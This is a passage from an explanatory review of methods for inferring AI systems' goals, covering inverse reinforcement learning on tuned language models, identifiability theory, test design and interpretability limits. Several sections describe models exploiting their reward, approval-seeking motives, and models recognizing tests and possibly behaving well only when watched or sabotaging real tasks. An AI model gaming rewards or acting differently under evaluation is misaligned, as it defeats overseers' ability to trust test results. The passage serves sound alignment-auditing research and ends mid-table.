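Splitting the data into rounds can then carry this false confidence from one round to the next. Suppose the second round contains the choice about the flawed plan, which separates the two motives, and the observer measures log-odds of 2 with an error of 0.1. Analyzing both rounds together gives a difference of 1.99 between the weights, close to the true value of 2. Passing the approximate posterior from the first round to the second gives only 1.33, because this method treats the earlier guess that the weights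 were equal as strong evidence. The effect is largest when later rounds contain new kinds of choice, which an auditor needs most.

The log-determinant is also a poor way to compare models. Bou and colleagues take its value of −1,285 for the 8-billion-parameter model as a sign that larger models' rewards are easier to identify. But that model represents a text with 4,096 numbers, twice as many as the smaller model. The log-determinant per weight is −0.31 for the larger model and −0.44 for the smaller one, so with the same prior, the larger model's weights are less certain on average.

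Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of an output's inferred reward and the output's distance from the training data. They conclude that the method identifies outputs whose inferred reward is unreliable. Much of this correlation follows from the formula for the variance. With uncorrelated weights, the variance of the reward is the sum of each weight's variance multiplied by the square of the corresponding feature. The researchers standardized the features, so an average text has values near zero and an unusual text has large values and therefore a large variance. Even the prior, which uses no observed behavior, gives four times the variance to a text that is twice as far from the average.

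The variance is still useful for spotting unusual inputs. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance ranked an affected output above an unaffected one 86 to 88 percent of the time, compared with about 55 to 58 percent for an ordinary toxicity score. But an auditor can't use the variance to detect two goals that agree on every familiar kind of text, because the approximation treats the directions in which they differ as known.

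### What retraining a model establishes

In the strongest test in *The Alignment Auditor*, which doesn't rely on the posterior's width, Bou and colleagues trained the original Llama-3.2-1B on the average reward function from each round. The estimates from rounds two to five reduced toxic outputs about as much as the true reward did, and the text stayed fluent. With the estimate from round one, the model learned to exploit the reward, avoiding toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And" and losing the topic.

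During retraining, a model tries outputs that neither the tuned nor the untuned model had produced, and a reward that is accurate on the recorded pairs can be wrong about these. If the single-round run in the ablation is the same as round one, its reward identified tuned outputs slightly more often than the final reward did, but still failed when a model optimized it. Retraining therefore tests whether an inferred reward stays accurate beyond the data it was inferred from.

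Passing the test shows that the inferred reward is a good substitute for the true one, for this starting model and this kind of prompt. It doesn't identify a unique reward function, since the estimates after rounds two, three, four and five all passed, though each was based on a different amount of data.

Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on inferred rewards, then used GPT-4 to compare them with the original tuned model. A score of 50 percent would mean no overall preference. Models trained on the inferred reward scored 48.1 percent, while direct preference optimization, which trains on the same pairs without building a separate reward function, scored 49.6 percent. A method can therefore reproduce the behavior at least as well without giving the observer an explicit goal to inspect.

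### Attempts to narrow the candidates

Patel, Bou and colleagues (*Learning from Failures*, 2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on difficult pairs of outputs. Their method, failure-aware IRL, flags pairs that the current reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and requires a larger gap between the two scores. They prove that fewer reward functions satisfy these stricter requirements.

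The proof is correct, but the smaller set of rewards gives no more information about the goal. Suppose the ordinary method requires the preferred output to score at least 0.8 higher in every pair, and the stricter one requires 1.6 in the flagged pairs. Any linear reward that meets the first requirement meets the second once we double all its weights. Doubling doesn't change how the reward ranks outputs, so every ranking that was possible before is still possible. The stricter gap can change which reward the search program finds, but that change comes from a preference the analyst added.

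The experiments used four models with 135 to 410 million parameters, 20,000 pairs of outputs for each model, and a toxicity classifier as the known true reward. For Pythia-410M, Patel and colleagues measured how well the inferred reward classified text, using the F1 score, and how far it was from the true reward, using a version of STARC that ranges from 0 to 2. F1 is high only if the reward finds most of the relevant cases and produces few false positives.

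| Method | F1 | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware with true labels, maximum margin | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware with true labels, maximum entropy | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware without labels, maximum margin | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware without labels, maximum entropy | 0.802 | 0.822 |

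The versions without labels classify best but are furthest from the true reward, so better classification doesn't reliably show that an inferred reward is closer to the true one. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels comes closest, which contradicts their own table. The versions that came closer used the true toxicity labels to find failures, and an auditor who doesn't know the objective has no such labels.

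The reward was still useful for training. In a test on another of the four models, training with it reduced toxic outputs to about 6 percent, compared with 9 percent for standard IRL and 4 percent for the true reward. When few pairs in the data contrasted a toxic completion with a non-toxic one, every method inferred a reward further from the true one, and the failure-aware method had no advantage.

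Beigi and colleagues report the closest match to known rewards. They tuned Llama-2-7B with each of five published reward models, then trained a separate network to distinguish the tuned model's completion from four by the untuned model. The inferred and true rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89. They also agreed on about nine tenths of the outputs in their top 10 percent, where the outputs of a model that exploits flaws in its reward are most likely to fall. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, but doubling it to 100,000 pairs brought no further gain.

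These comparisons use the training reward as the true reward, but a model can learn a different goal. An imperfect correlation could therefore mean that the inference was wrong, or that it was right and the model had learned something else. An experimenter who knows only the training reward can't tell which.

The second half of the method breaks the inferred reward into features and identifies those that contribute unusually strongly to outputs known to exploit the reward. In a model trained with a bias toward long answers, it found 22 such features, including ones for padding, restatement and needless caveats. This step requires about 100 to 500 labeled examples of the bad behavior, which Beigi and colleagues acknowledge limits the method when auditors don't know what to look for.

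### Looking for objectives nobody listed

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) addresses that problem with a program called Obj-Disco, which produces a weighted list of objectives in plain English, such as "increase response length and verbosity". Besides the model's behavior, Obj-Disco needs copies of the model saved at several points during training, and the scores that the training reward gives to outputs.

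At each step, the program finds the prompts where the current list explains the reward scores worst, shows a language model how the answers to those prompts changed during training, and has it name the trend. The program keeps the proposal that most improves prediction of the scores, provided other language models can apply the description consistently and the trend is regular.

In one set of tests, the researchers built the reward from three objectives of their own, so they knew the true answer. A new model trained on the discovered list of objectives consistently earned over 90 percent as much of the true reward as a model trained on the true reward itself. Results were similar for several published reward models. This score measures whether the list works as a substitute for the original objectives, so a different list that correlates with them could also score well.

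Obj-Disco found that training with a published reward model for helpfulness, whose objectives nobody had written down, rewarded clear and specific advice but also more permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. An AI judge flagged at least one misaligned objective among Obj-Disco's results in 59 percent of 34 trials. A simpler method that asked a language model to list the objectives in one go never found one, and a fixed list of 15 objectives prepared by people did so in 44 percent of trials.

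Although all 34 trials concerned the same reward model, the list contained no misaligned objective in 14 of them. An auditor who ran the program once could easily have missed the problem. The descriptions are also hard for people to check. When participants saw sample answers selected to illustrate an objective and had to identify that objective from four options, they were right 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

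Chen and colleagues explain what the training reward encourages. This helps a developer, who has the scores and the saved copies of the model, but it doesn't directly show what the finished model is trying to do.

### Fitting utilities to stated choices

Other researchers study finished commercial models, whose true objectives they don't know. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a model of polite speech from psychology. In a typical scenario, someone asks what a friend thought of their cake, and the friend privately gives it one star out of five. The language model picks what the friend would say from four adjectives and their negations, such as "not amazing".

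The behavioral model is a Boltzmann rule in which a remark's utility is a weighted sum of three parts: how accurately it informs the listener, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to show. Murthy and colleagues put a uniform prior on the weights and fitted them to the answers of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Versions that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information than to the listener's feelings. On held-out answers, the inferred weights had half the error of randomly chosen ones.

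This model uses only a few weights to fit many scenarios and could have fitted badly, so a good fit is informative. But the analyst chose the three motives in advance, so any other motive that affects the answers, such as repeating what people usually say about cakes, would appear as a mixture of the three. In the original wording, the language model predicts what a character would say, which is different from acting on its own preferences. Murthy and colleagues therefore also tested versions in the first and second person.

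The inferred weights also depend heavily on instructions. Telling a model to be informative or kind shifted its weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same instruction shifts people's. The weights may therefore describe the role set by the prompt more than a lasting goal of the model. In smaller open models, where the researchers could track the inferred weights during training, most of the change came in the first quarter. The base model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method.

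*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) applies the same general idea more broadly by fitting utilities to language models' stated choices. The fit can fail, so it tests whether those choices are consistent. A set of 100 outcomes has 4,950 pairs, but a utility function over them has only 99 numbers that affect its predictions, since adding a constant to every utility changes nothing. If 99 numbers predict thousands of choices, the stated preferences are largely consistent.

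Different objectives can produce the same consistent preferences. A model could give the same answers because it wants the outcomes it picks, because it expects people to approve of those answers, or because it is reproducing common opinions from its training text. To tell these apart, an observer would need situations in which the model has to act on its stated preference, or in which the choice people would approve of differs from the one the model says it prefers.

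## Which new behavioral tests rule out candidate goals?

A new test can rule out a candidate goal only if the goals that still fit the observed behavior predict different responses to it. Adding tests on which those goals agree can make an observer more certain of how the system will respond, but doesn't help identify its goal. With well-chosen tests, an observer can in theory narrow the candidates down to one reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. The theory assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, but AI systems can sometimes recognize a test.

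The two assistants from the three-weight example show how much the choice of test matters. The first has a weight of 2 on helpfulness and 0 on approval, and the second has 0 on helpfulness and 2 on approval. Suppose an observer starts out considering them equally likely and is watching the first. The last column shows roughly how many choices it takes for the odds to reach 100 to 1 in favor of the first assistant.

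| Test | Picks the more helpful reply if it cares about helpfulness | Picks it if it cares about approval | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders approve of exactly the replies that help | 88% | 88% | no number is enough |
| Approval differs slightly from helpfulness, (1,0.9,0) | 88% | 86% | about 2,100 |
| The user is proud of a flawed plan, (1,−1,0) | 88% | 12% | about 3 |

Each choice the assistant makes multiplies the odds between the two goals by the ratio of that choice's probabilities under them. When the assistant points out a flaw, that ratio is 88 to 12, so the odds rise by a factor of 7.4. When graders approve of exactly the replies that help, the ratio is always 1. Rewording the question in a thousand ways doesn't change this, because every version adds the same row, (1,1,0), to the forward map. The repeated rows reduce the noise in that one measurement but don't change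 the null space.

### Choosing the environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an experimenter can learn by choosing the agent's environments. They assume that the agent always acts optimally, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the experimenter sees its complete policy in each environment. In their strongest result, the experimenter can also set any transition probabilities. The algorithm has three steps:

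1. Find the best and worst states. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two is at least as good. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst.
2. Call the worst state's reward 0 and the best state's 1. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there forever and taking a gamble, which leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent stays, the state's reward is at least 1 − α. If it gambles, the reward is at most 1 − α.
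3. Change α and repeat, halving the range of possible rewards each time. This also works for all states at once.

The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the largest acceptable error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough: 7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles.

Suppose a coding agent most wants to finish a task properly, which we score as 1, and least wants to report failure, which we score as 0. We want to know how much it values a shortcut that only passes the tests. If it prefers the shortcut to an even chance of finishing properly or reporting failure, it values the shortcut at 0.5 or more. If it still prefers the shortcut when the chance of finishing properly rises to 75 percent, it values the shortcut at 0.75 or more.

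The scale and zero point of the rewards remain unknown, but Amin and Singh treat these as just a choice of units, like dollars or cents. A constant reward also still fits the observed behavior, so the algorithm guarantees a correct answer only for agents that prefer some outcomes to others.

Experimenters rarely have this much control. A psychologist can move the walls of a mouse's maze but can't make the mouse jump from one corner to another. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to square x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y and pass through y when that doesn't lengthen its path. If the agent goes to y when x is 11 steps away and y is only 4, then y has some value. With a discount factor of 0.8, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, of the reward at x.

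For a limited menu of environments, one proposed rule picks the environment whose least informative outcome would still eliminate the largest volume of candidate reward functions. The rule needs n · ln(V/ε) environments to come within ε of the best result that any strategy could guarantee with n environments, where V is the starting volume. The volume depends on a measure over reward functions, so a prior also affects the choice of tests. In simulated mazes where the best square was worth 10, every maze tried on its own left the inferred reward for some square off by more than 5, even in the best case.

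### Two environments or two discount factors

If the agent makes mistakes in a known pattern, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues prove this for maximal-entropy agents with rewards of the form R(s,a). One policy leaves one free number per state, the potential Φ(s). An agent with the same reward but a different environment or discount factor has its own free potential, Ψ(s). A wrong reward function can fit both policies only if shaping by Φ in one environment changes the rewards in exactly the same way as shaping by Ψ in the other, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts it. For every state and action, this requires

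γ₁ Σ P₁(s' | s,a) · Φ(s') − Φ(s) = γ₂ Σ P₂(s' | s,a) · Ψ(s') − Ψ(s)

Constant potentials always solve these equations, and they only add the same constant to every reward. Cao and colleagues call the two environments "value-distinguishing" if every solution has at least one constant potential. In that case, the two policies together determine the reward function up to a constant. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and only 2n unknowns, so the condition usually holds if actions affect the next state in varied enough ways.

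In the two-state world, we can check it by hand. Suppose we watch the agent with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. The equations are:

- staying in A: −0.1 · Φ(A) = −0.01 · Ψ(A)
- staying in B: −0.1 · Φ(B) = −0.01 · Ψ(B)
- moving from A to B: 0.9 · Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 0.99 · Ψ(B) − Ψ(A)
- moving from B to A: 0.9 · Φ(A) − Φ(B) = 0.99 · Ψ(A) − Ψ(B)

The equations for staying make Ψ ten times Φ in both states. Substituting this into either equation for moving gives Φ(A) = Φ(B), so both potentials are constant. For example, R1 and R2 produced identical behavior at a discount factor of 0.9 but opposite preferences at 0.99. Changing the discount factor made predictions unreliable, but it also shows which of the two reward functions is right.

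A small change in the discount factor can identify the reward in principle but leave the estimate too sensitive to measurement error to be useful. Suppose Φ(A) is 0 and Φ(B) is an unknown X. For a Boltzmann agent with β = 1, the log-odds of ending in B at a new discount factor γ' are 1 − X(γ' − 0.9). An error of 0.1 in the measured log-odds then causes an error in X of about 1.1 if γ' is 0.99, but of 100 if γ' is 0.901. Cao and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the ratio of the largest singular value of the equations to the second smallest, since the smallest is always zero.

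Testers can't set an AI system's discount factor directly, but they can imitate a lower one by giving the task a fixed chance of ending at every step. This works only if the system knows the task might end this way and expects no reward after it does.

### What more environments can and can't add

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into one that a computer can easily check. They wrote the equations as a matrix with 2n columns, one for each unknown potential. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, which leaves only one unknown free. In 100 random trials with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often moves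 went astray, and for two agents on the same grid with different discount factors but no other differences.

No number of environments is enough to identify an agent's goal if part of the state changes independently of what the agent does. For example, if an agent gets a bonus on rainy days but can't affect the weather, the bonus never influences its choices, so observing them can't reveal it. In an investment model with 400 states, where a firm's productivity varied by chance, Rolland and colleagues found a matrix rank of 552 instead of the 799 needed.

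A language model that answers single prompts doesn't control which prompt it gets, just as an agent doesn't control the weather, so the RLHF studies could infer rewards only up to an added constant for each prompt. Testers could remove some of this ambiguity by letting the model choose which of two questions to answer.

Rolland and colleagues also show when the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter. If observing an agent in a new environment would not rule out any more reward functions, then every remaining candidate leads to optimal behavior there. Otherwise, at least one candidate gives a wrong policy there. On a grid with random wind, observing agents in environments with different winds added information up to the fourth environment, and further agents added none. The reward was still not identifiable, but the inferred one produced the right policy under a new pattern of wind.

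However the test environments are chosen, inferring an agent's goal still requires an assumption about its planner, which is how it turns goals into actions. For example, if an agent picked the worst options for its goal, Amin and Singh's algorithm would return the exact opposite of that goal.

### Choosing each test in light of the last

Other agents can be part of the environment too. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds with a Boltzmann choice. For example, rangers choose how to patrol a park, and poachers then choose where to go. The poachers' choices depend on their rewards averaged over the patrols. If the rangers never change their patrol policy, they learn only about those averages, however long they watch. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data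 from one fixed policy lets the leader reliably plan a good policy.

Their method instead picks each new policy for its Fisher information, a measure of how much the response should reduce the uncertainty about the follower's weights. For a choice between two options, the Fisher information is

β² · p(1 − p) · x xᵀ

where x lists the differences between the options' features and p is the probability of choosing one of them. A good test needs an x that points in a direction earlier tests left uncertain. It also needs a choice whose result is hard to predict, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice and only 0.001 for one that is 99.9 percent certain. Amin and Singh's gambles work in a similar way, since each asks about the middle of the range still in doubt.

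With this method, the leader's expected loss from relying on the inferred reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K observations, so halving the loss takes four times as much data. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general. The 1/√K guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with how strongly the follower responds to its rewards. In a simulated park, the method did about as well as the alternatives or better. It assumes that the follower responds to each policy on its merits and never tries to mislead the leader.

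### Decisions that work for every fitting goal

Testers don't always need a unique answer, because some decisions are acceptable under every goal that fits the observed behavior. Suppose a company wants the assistant to review flawed business plans. It knows only that the assistant's weights on helpfulness and approval are not negative and add up to 2, which means the assistant will miss between 12 and 88 percent of the flaws. If a missed flaw costs 10, the expected cost per plan is between 1.2 and 8.8. If a human check costs 2 and catches every flaw, paying for the check limits the loss to 2 per plan, whatever the weights are. Learning the true weights would save the company at most another 0.8 per plan.

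Lazzati and Metelli take a worst-case approach to estimating how much better one policy is than another under an unknown reward function. Their algorithm finds the smallest difference m and the largest difference M allowed by any reward function that fits the data. The midpoint, (M + m)/2, is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, (M − m)/2.

In one example, a simulated person named Alice values three kinds of object on a road. Six pieces of feedback about her preferences are consistent with a difference in value between two driving policies of anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The estimate that minimizes the worst-case error is 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82, and the true value is 0.39. An analyst who picked any reward function that fits the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't show which policy Alice prefers, and determining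 that would require more feedback.

The company in the example above can stop testing much sooner. For both, the useful tests are those that shrink the range for the decision at hand, which may not be the ones that shrink the whole fitting set fastest. The guarantee also depends on limits the analyst sets in advance. Lazzati and Metelli restrict every reward to between 0 and 1, because without some limit the worst case could be arbitrarily bad.

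### When the system can recognize a test

A language model can respond to signs that it is being tested. Tests that distinguish between candidate goals may be especially easy to recognize, because they often rely on situations that rarely come up in normal use.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyzes this problem formally, using these definitions:

- An evaluation regime E is a finite test procedure. It covers a limited set of possible interactions, H_E.
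- A hypothesis θ describes how the system would behave in every possible interaction, for example because it has a certain goal. It gives the probability π_θ(a | h,z) of response a after interaction h, given a signal z.
- The signal z is anything the system can observe that is correlated with the evaluation, such as the style of the prompts. The system is evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on such a signal, even if it never forms the thought that this is a test.
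- Two hypotheses are indistinguishable under E if they assign the same probability to every possible set of test results.

The theorem assumes that the tester observes behavior only in H_E, that behavior depends on z under some of the hypotheses considered, and that two different hypotheses predict the same behavior throughout H_E but different behavior elsewhere. No test within H_E can then distinguish those two hypotheses by behavior alone. This is because the probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's prompts and the system's responses, averaged over the signal. Those probabilities and the signal's distribution are the same under both hypotheses, so every transcript is equally likely under both.

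The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two hypotheses match throughout H_E, which can hold without evaluation awareness. It held for the CoinRun agents until researchers moved the coin. Awareness matters because it can keep a new test like that from distinguishing the hypotheses. If the assistant that seeks approval recognizes the flawed plan as a test and expects the testers to approve of honesty, it points out the flaw, just as the assistant that cares about helpfulness does. The most informative test in the table then no longer separates them. Santos-Grueiro also demonstrates with a small language model that behavior can depend on evaluation signals in this way.

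Testing is still useful despite the theorem. A failed test reveals a problem, and a passed test counts against any hypothesis that predicted failure. But passing doesn't count against the hypothesis that the system behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behavior can differ between tests and real use:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any kind of response. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the system can learn from its observations about whether it is in a test. If the system could guess correctly at most 55 percent of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most 10 percentage points. At 75 percent, V is at most 51 points.

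This is a good reason to make tests realistic, but the guarantee is weak for rare and serious misbehavior. A difference of 10 points would allow a system that never sabotages its work in tests to sabotage one in ten real tasks. To limit the difference to one in a thousand, the system's best guess about whether it is being tested would have to be right no more than 50.05 percent of the time. Testers also can't easily confirm that they have reached such a level, because a more capable system might be able to tell tests from real use even if a classifier trained to do so fails.

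Testers can instead vary the signal deliberately, as Højmark and colleagues did in the odd-number example by planting information about what a grader would reward. This test distinguishes the goal of pleasing the grader from the goal of helping the user only if the model treats the planted information as true.

### Signs of test recognition in released models

Recent models sometimes recognize tests. In about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated assessment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested, especially when the scenario was strange (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic still judged the model safe but called the result an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

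These counts are hard to interpret because they include only what a model writes down. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware or might just state its awareness less often. Forkast favors the second explanation because GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor at a similar level of reasoning effort. This evidence is suggestive, but a model can think about how graders will score an answer without suspecting that its alignment is being tested.

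OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that this result should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. A model that recognizes a test may still behave well for reasons other than being tested, but its good result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

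## What does evidence from inside the model add?

Evidence from inside a model can distinguish between goals that lead to the same behavior, because two models can give identical answers but compute them differently. But researchers first have to work out what the internal signals represent, which is another inverse problem because several explanations of a network's workings can fit the same measurements.

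Geophysicists face a similar situation when they add seismic data to gravity data. Seismic waves pass through the Earth, so their travel times depend on the material at each depth and can show differences that cancel out in the gravity field. But travel times depend on wave speed, not directly on density, so geophysicists need to know or assume how speed and density are related to each other before they can combine the two surveys.

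### Editing one motive at a time

In the earlier example, the assistant's helpfulness and approval always vary together. Suppose researchers have found which of its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a question, encode each reply's expected approval from graders. They edit these activations so that the more helpful reply scores 1 lower on expected approval than the other reply, instead of 1 higher. If nothing else changes, the log-odds of choosing the more helpful reply fall by twice the weight on approval.

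| Weights on helpfulness and approval | Picks the more helpful reply before the edit | After an edit to expected approval only | After an edit that also lowers expected helpfulness by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| 1 and 1 | 88% | 50% | 27% |
| 0 and 2 | 88% | 12% | 12% |

The clean edit adds the row (0,1,0) to the forward map, so researchers can determine all three weights. The edit works on an ordinary question, so they don't need to invent a situation, like the flawed plan, that the assistant might recognize as a test.

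The last column shows how the edit can give an ambiguous result. If the assistant picks the more helpful reply 50 percent of the time after the edit, it may have both motives, or it may care only about helpfulness and the edit may have changed more than the researchers intended. The researchers can't tell which without other evidence about what the edited activations represent.

### Probes, features and interventions

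Researchers have three main ways of measuring what happens inside a network:

- A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether graders will approve of a reply, from the network's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers name the features afterward, usually by reading the texts that activate each one most. This can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but the names are the researchers' interpretations.
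- An intervention changes some activations and measures the effect on the output. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy activations from one run into the other.

A probe or a feature can show that a model has some information, but not whether the model acts on it. An assistant that cares only about helpfulness may still predict what graders will think, so a probe could find expected approval both in that assistant and in one that seeks approval. An intervention can distinguish them, because changing expected approval affects only the approval-seeking assistant's choices. Sen Sharma and colleagues used this kind of intervention when they made a model write a particular programming step by copying an encoding.

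### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers with access to a network can read every weight and activation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough to identify a single explanation of how the network works. They used networks small enough for a computer to check huge numbers of possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute XOR, which equals 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

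Several combinations of simpler logical operations compute XOR. One algorithm checks whether A or B is on and then rules out the case where both are. Another checks for A without B and for B without A, then combines the results. An explanation of the network has to identify which operations the network carries out and which neurons carry out each one.

In one of their two searches for explanations, Méloux and colleagues began with the network and looked for circuits, which are parts that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits. On average, there were 536 ways to label the neurons in a circuit as logical operations that matched their activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

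They also began with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the steps of each. To test a match, they took the neurons' values from a run on one input, inserted them into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This is called an interchange intervention. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

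As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. The true numbers are higher, because the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had only one explanation based on circuits.

Some of these explanations may differ only in unimportant details, such as whether a circuit includes a neuron that contributes little. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise added in training, so there is little evidence to rule explanations out. When a network had to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A language model uses the same parts for far more functions, which may narrow the possibilities further.

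Size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who believes this should show why.

### When the map does the computing

Networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so a step in an algorithm may not match any particular group of them. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They assign each step of the algorithm its own coordinates, swap the values of those coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations and see what the network does.

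Most studies allow only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the space of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without this limit, the method can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it. The main conditions are that every layer's activations still identify the input, that some activations in each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

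If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input, run the algorithm itself and store the results in the new coordinates. When it converts those results back into activations, it can choose ones that make the network give whatever output the algorithm predicts. Every intervention then has the expected effect, whether or not the network uses that algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and says that Kristi gave something away, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. The candidate algorithm picks the answer based on the order in which the names appear. The researchers looked for this algorithm in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, they found a perfect match even in untrained models with random weights.

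A researcher using a flexible enough map could therefore find both a truth-seeking and an approval-seeking algorithm in the same assistant, as long as both algorithms give the right answers on the questions used.

### Limiting the maps and testing new predictions

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps matched the algorithm poorly at first, improved as the model learned the task, and matched it almost perfectly by the end of training. This suggests that linear maps reflect something the model learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes predicted the correct answer more often than the model itself did, so even they may perform part of the computation.

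Limiting the map, like choosing a prior, gives a more definite answer, but that answer is right only if the model stores the information in the form the map assumes. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to believe that the features they are studying are stored linearly. Others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

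Another reply is to require an explanation to predict the results of interventions that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues fitted maps on sentences with one set of names. The maps worked well on new sentences with those names, but their accuracy was low on sentences with different names. The choice of test therefore matters as much here as it does for behavior. Researchers who think they have found an assistant's estimate of approval should test it on kinds of questions they didn't use to find it, especially ones where approval and helpfulness conflict.

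Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. An explanation of a network may likewise be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. This standard is reasonable when the competing explanations agree about the cases that matter, but it doesn't help if one predicts that the assistant will tell the truth when graders are mistaken and another predicts that it won't.

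If uniqueness matters, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards. For example, researchers could accept an explanation only if it accounts for all of the network's activity and interventions show that any parts it leaves out make no difference. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

### Whether there is a goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that better tools would solve the problem, because a goal may not be the kind of thing a probe can find. They give several reasons:

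- The same goal can have many implementations, in different systems or even within one system. A probe that recognizes one of them may miss the others.
- A goal can depend on the environment. A mouse may reliably find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all.
- There is no natural limit to how finely we can describe a goal. The mouse might want any cheese, this particular piece, or cheese now but not tomorrow.

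They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, which is close to the intentional stance, a measurement shows how well a chosen model of agency fits a system. They recommend studying how agents behave in realistic simulations instead.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Both linear and nonlinear classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly.

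That conclusion is too strong. A network's weights determine everything it does, so they must contain the information about its task, and anyone could recover it by running the network on examples of both tasks. But raw weights are hard to compare across networks, partly because neurons in hidden layers can be reordered without changing what the network computes. Most probes read activations in a single trained model, where the neurons' order is fixed. The experiment is better evidence that a probe built for one model may not work on another.

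The yellow cheese example is harder to answer, but internal evidence is still useful there. If researchers find that the mouse is following the color yellow, they can predict that it will also chase a yellow toy. Someone who knew only that it always finds the cheese would not expect this. Similarly, the CoinRun agents reached the coin in training by following something else. What a system tracks internally may predict its behavior in new situations better than the goal an observer would assign to it.

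Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

### Reading a maze-solving model

Arghal and colleagues tried to read a language model's beliefs and plans in the maze experiments described earlier. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, saw a text version of the whole maze and had to reach a marked square. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The researchers trained probes on activations from just before the model began to reason and from just after it finished.

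| What the probe predicted | Accuracy before reasoning | Accuracy after reasoning |
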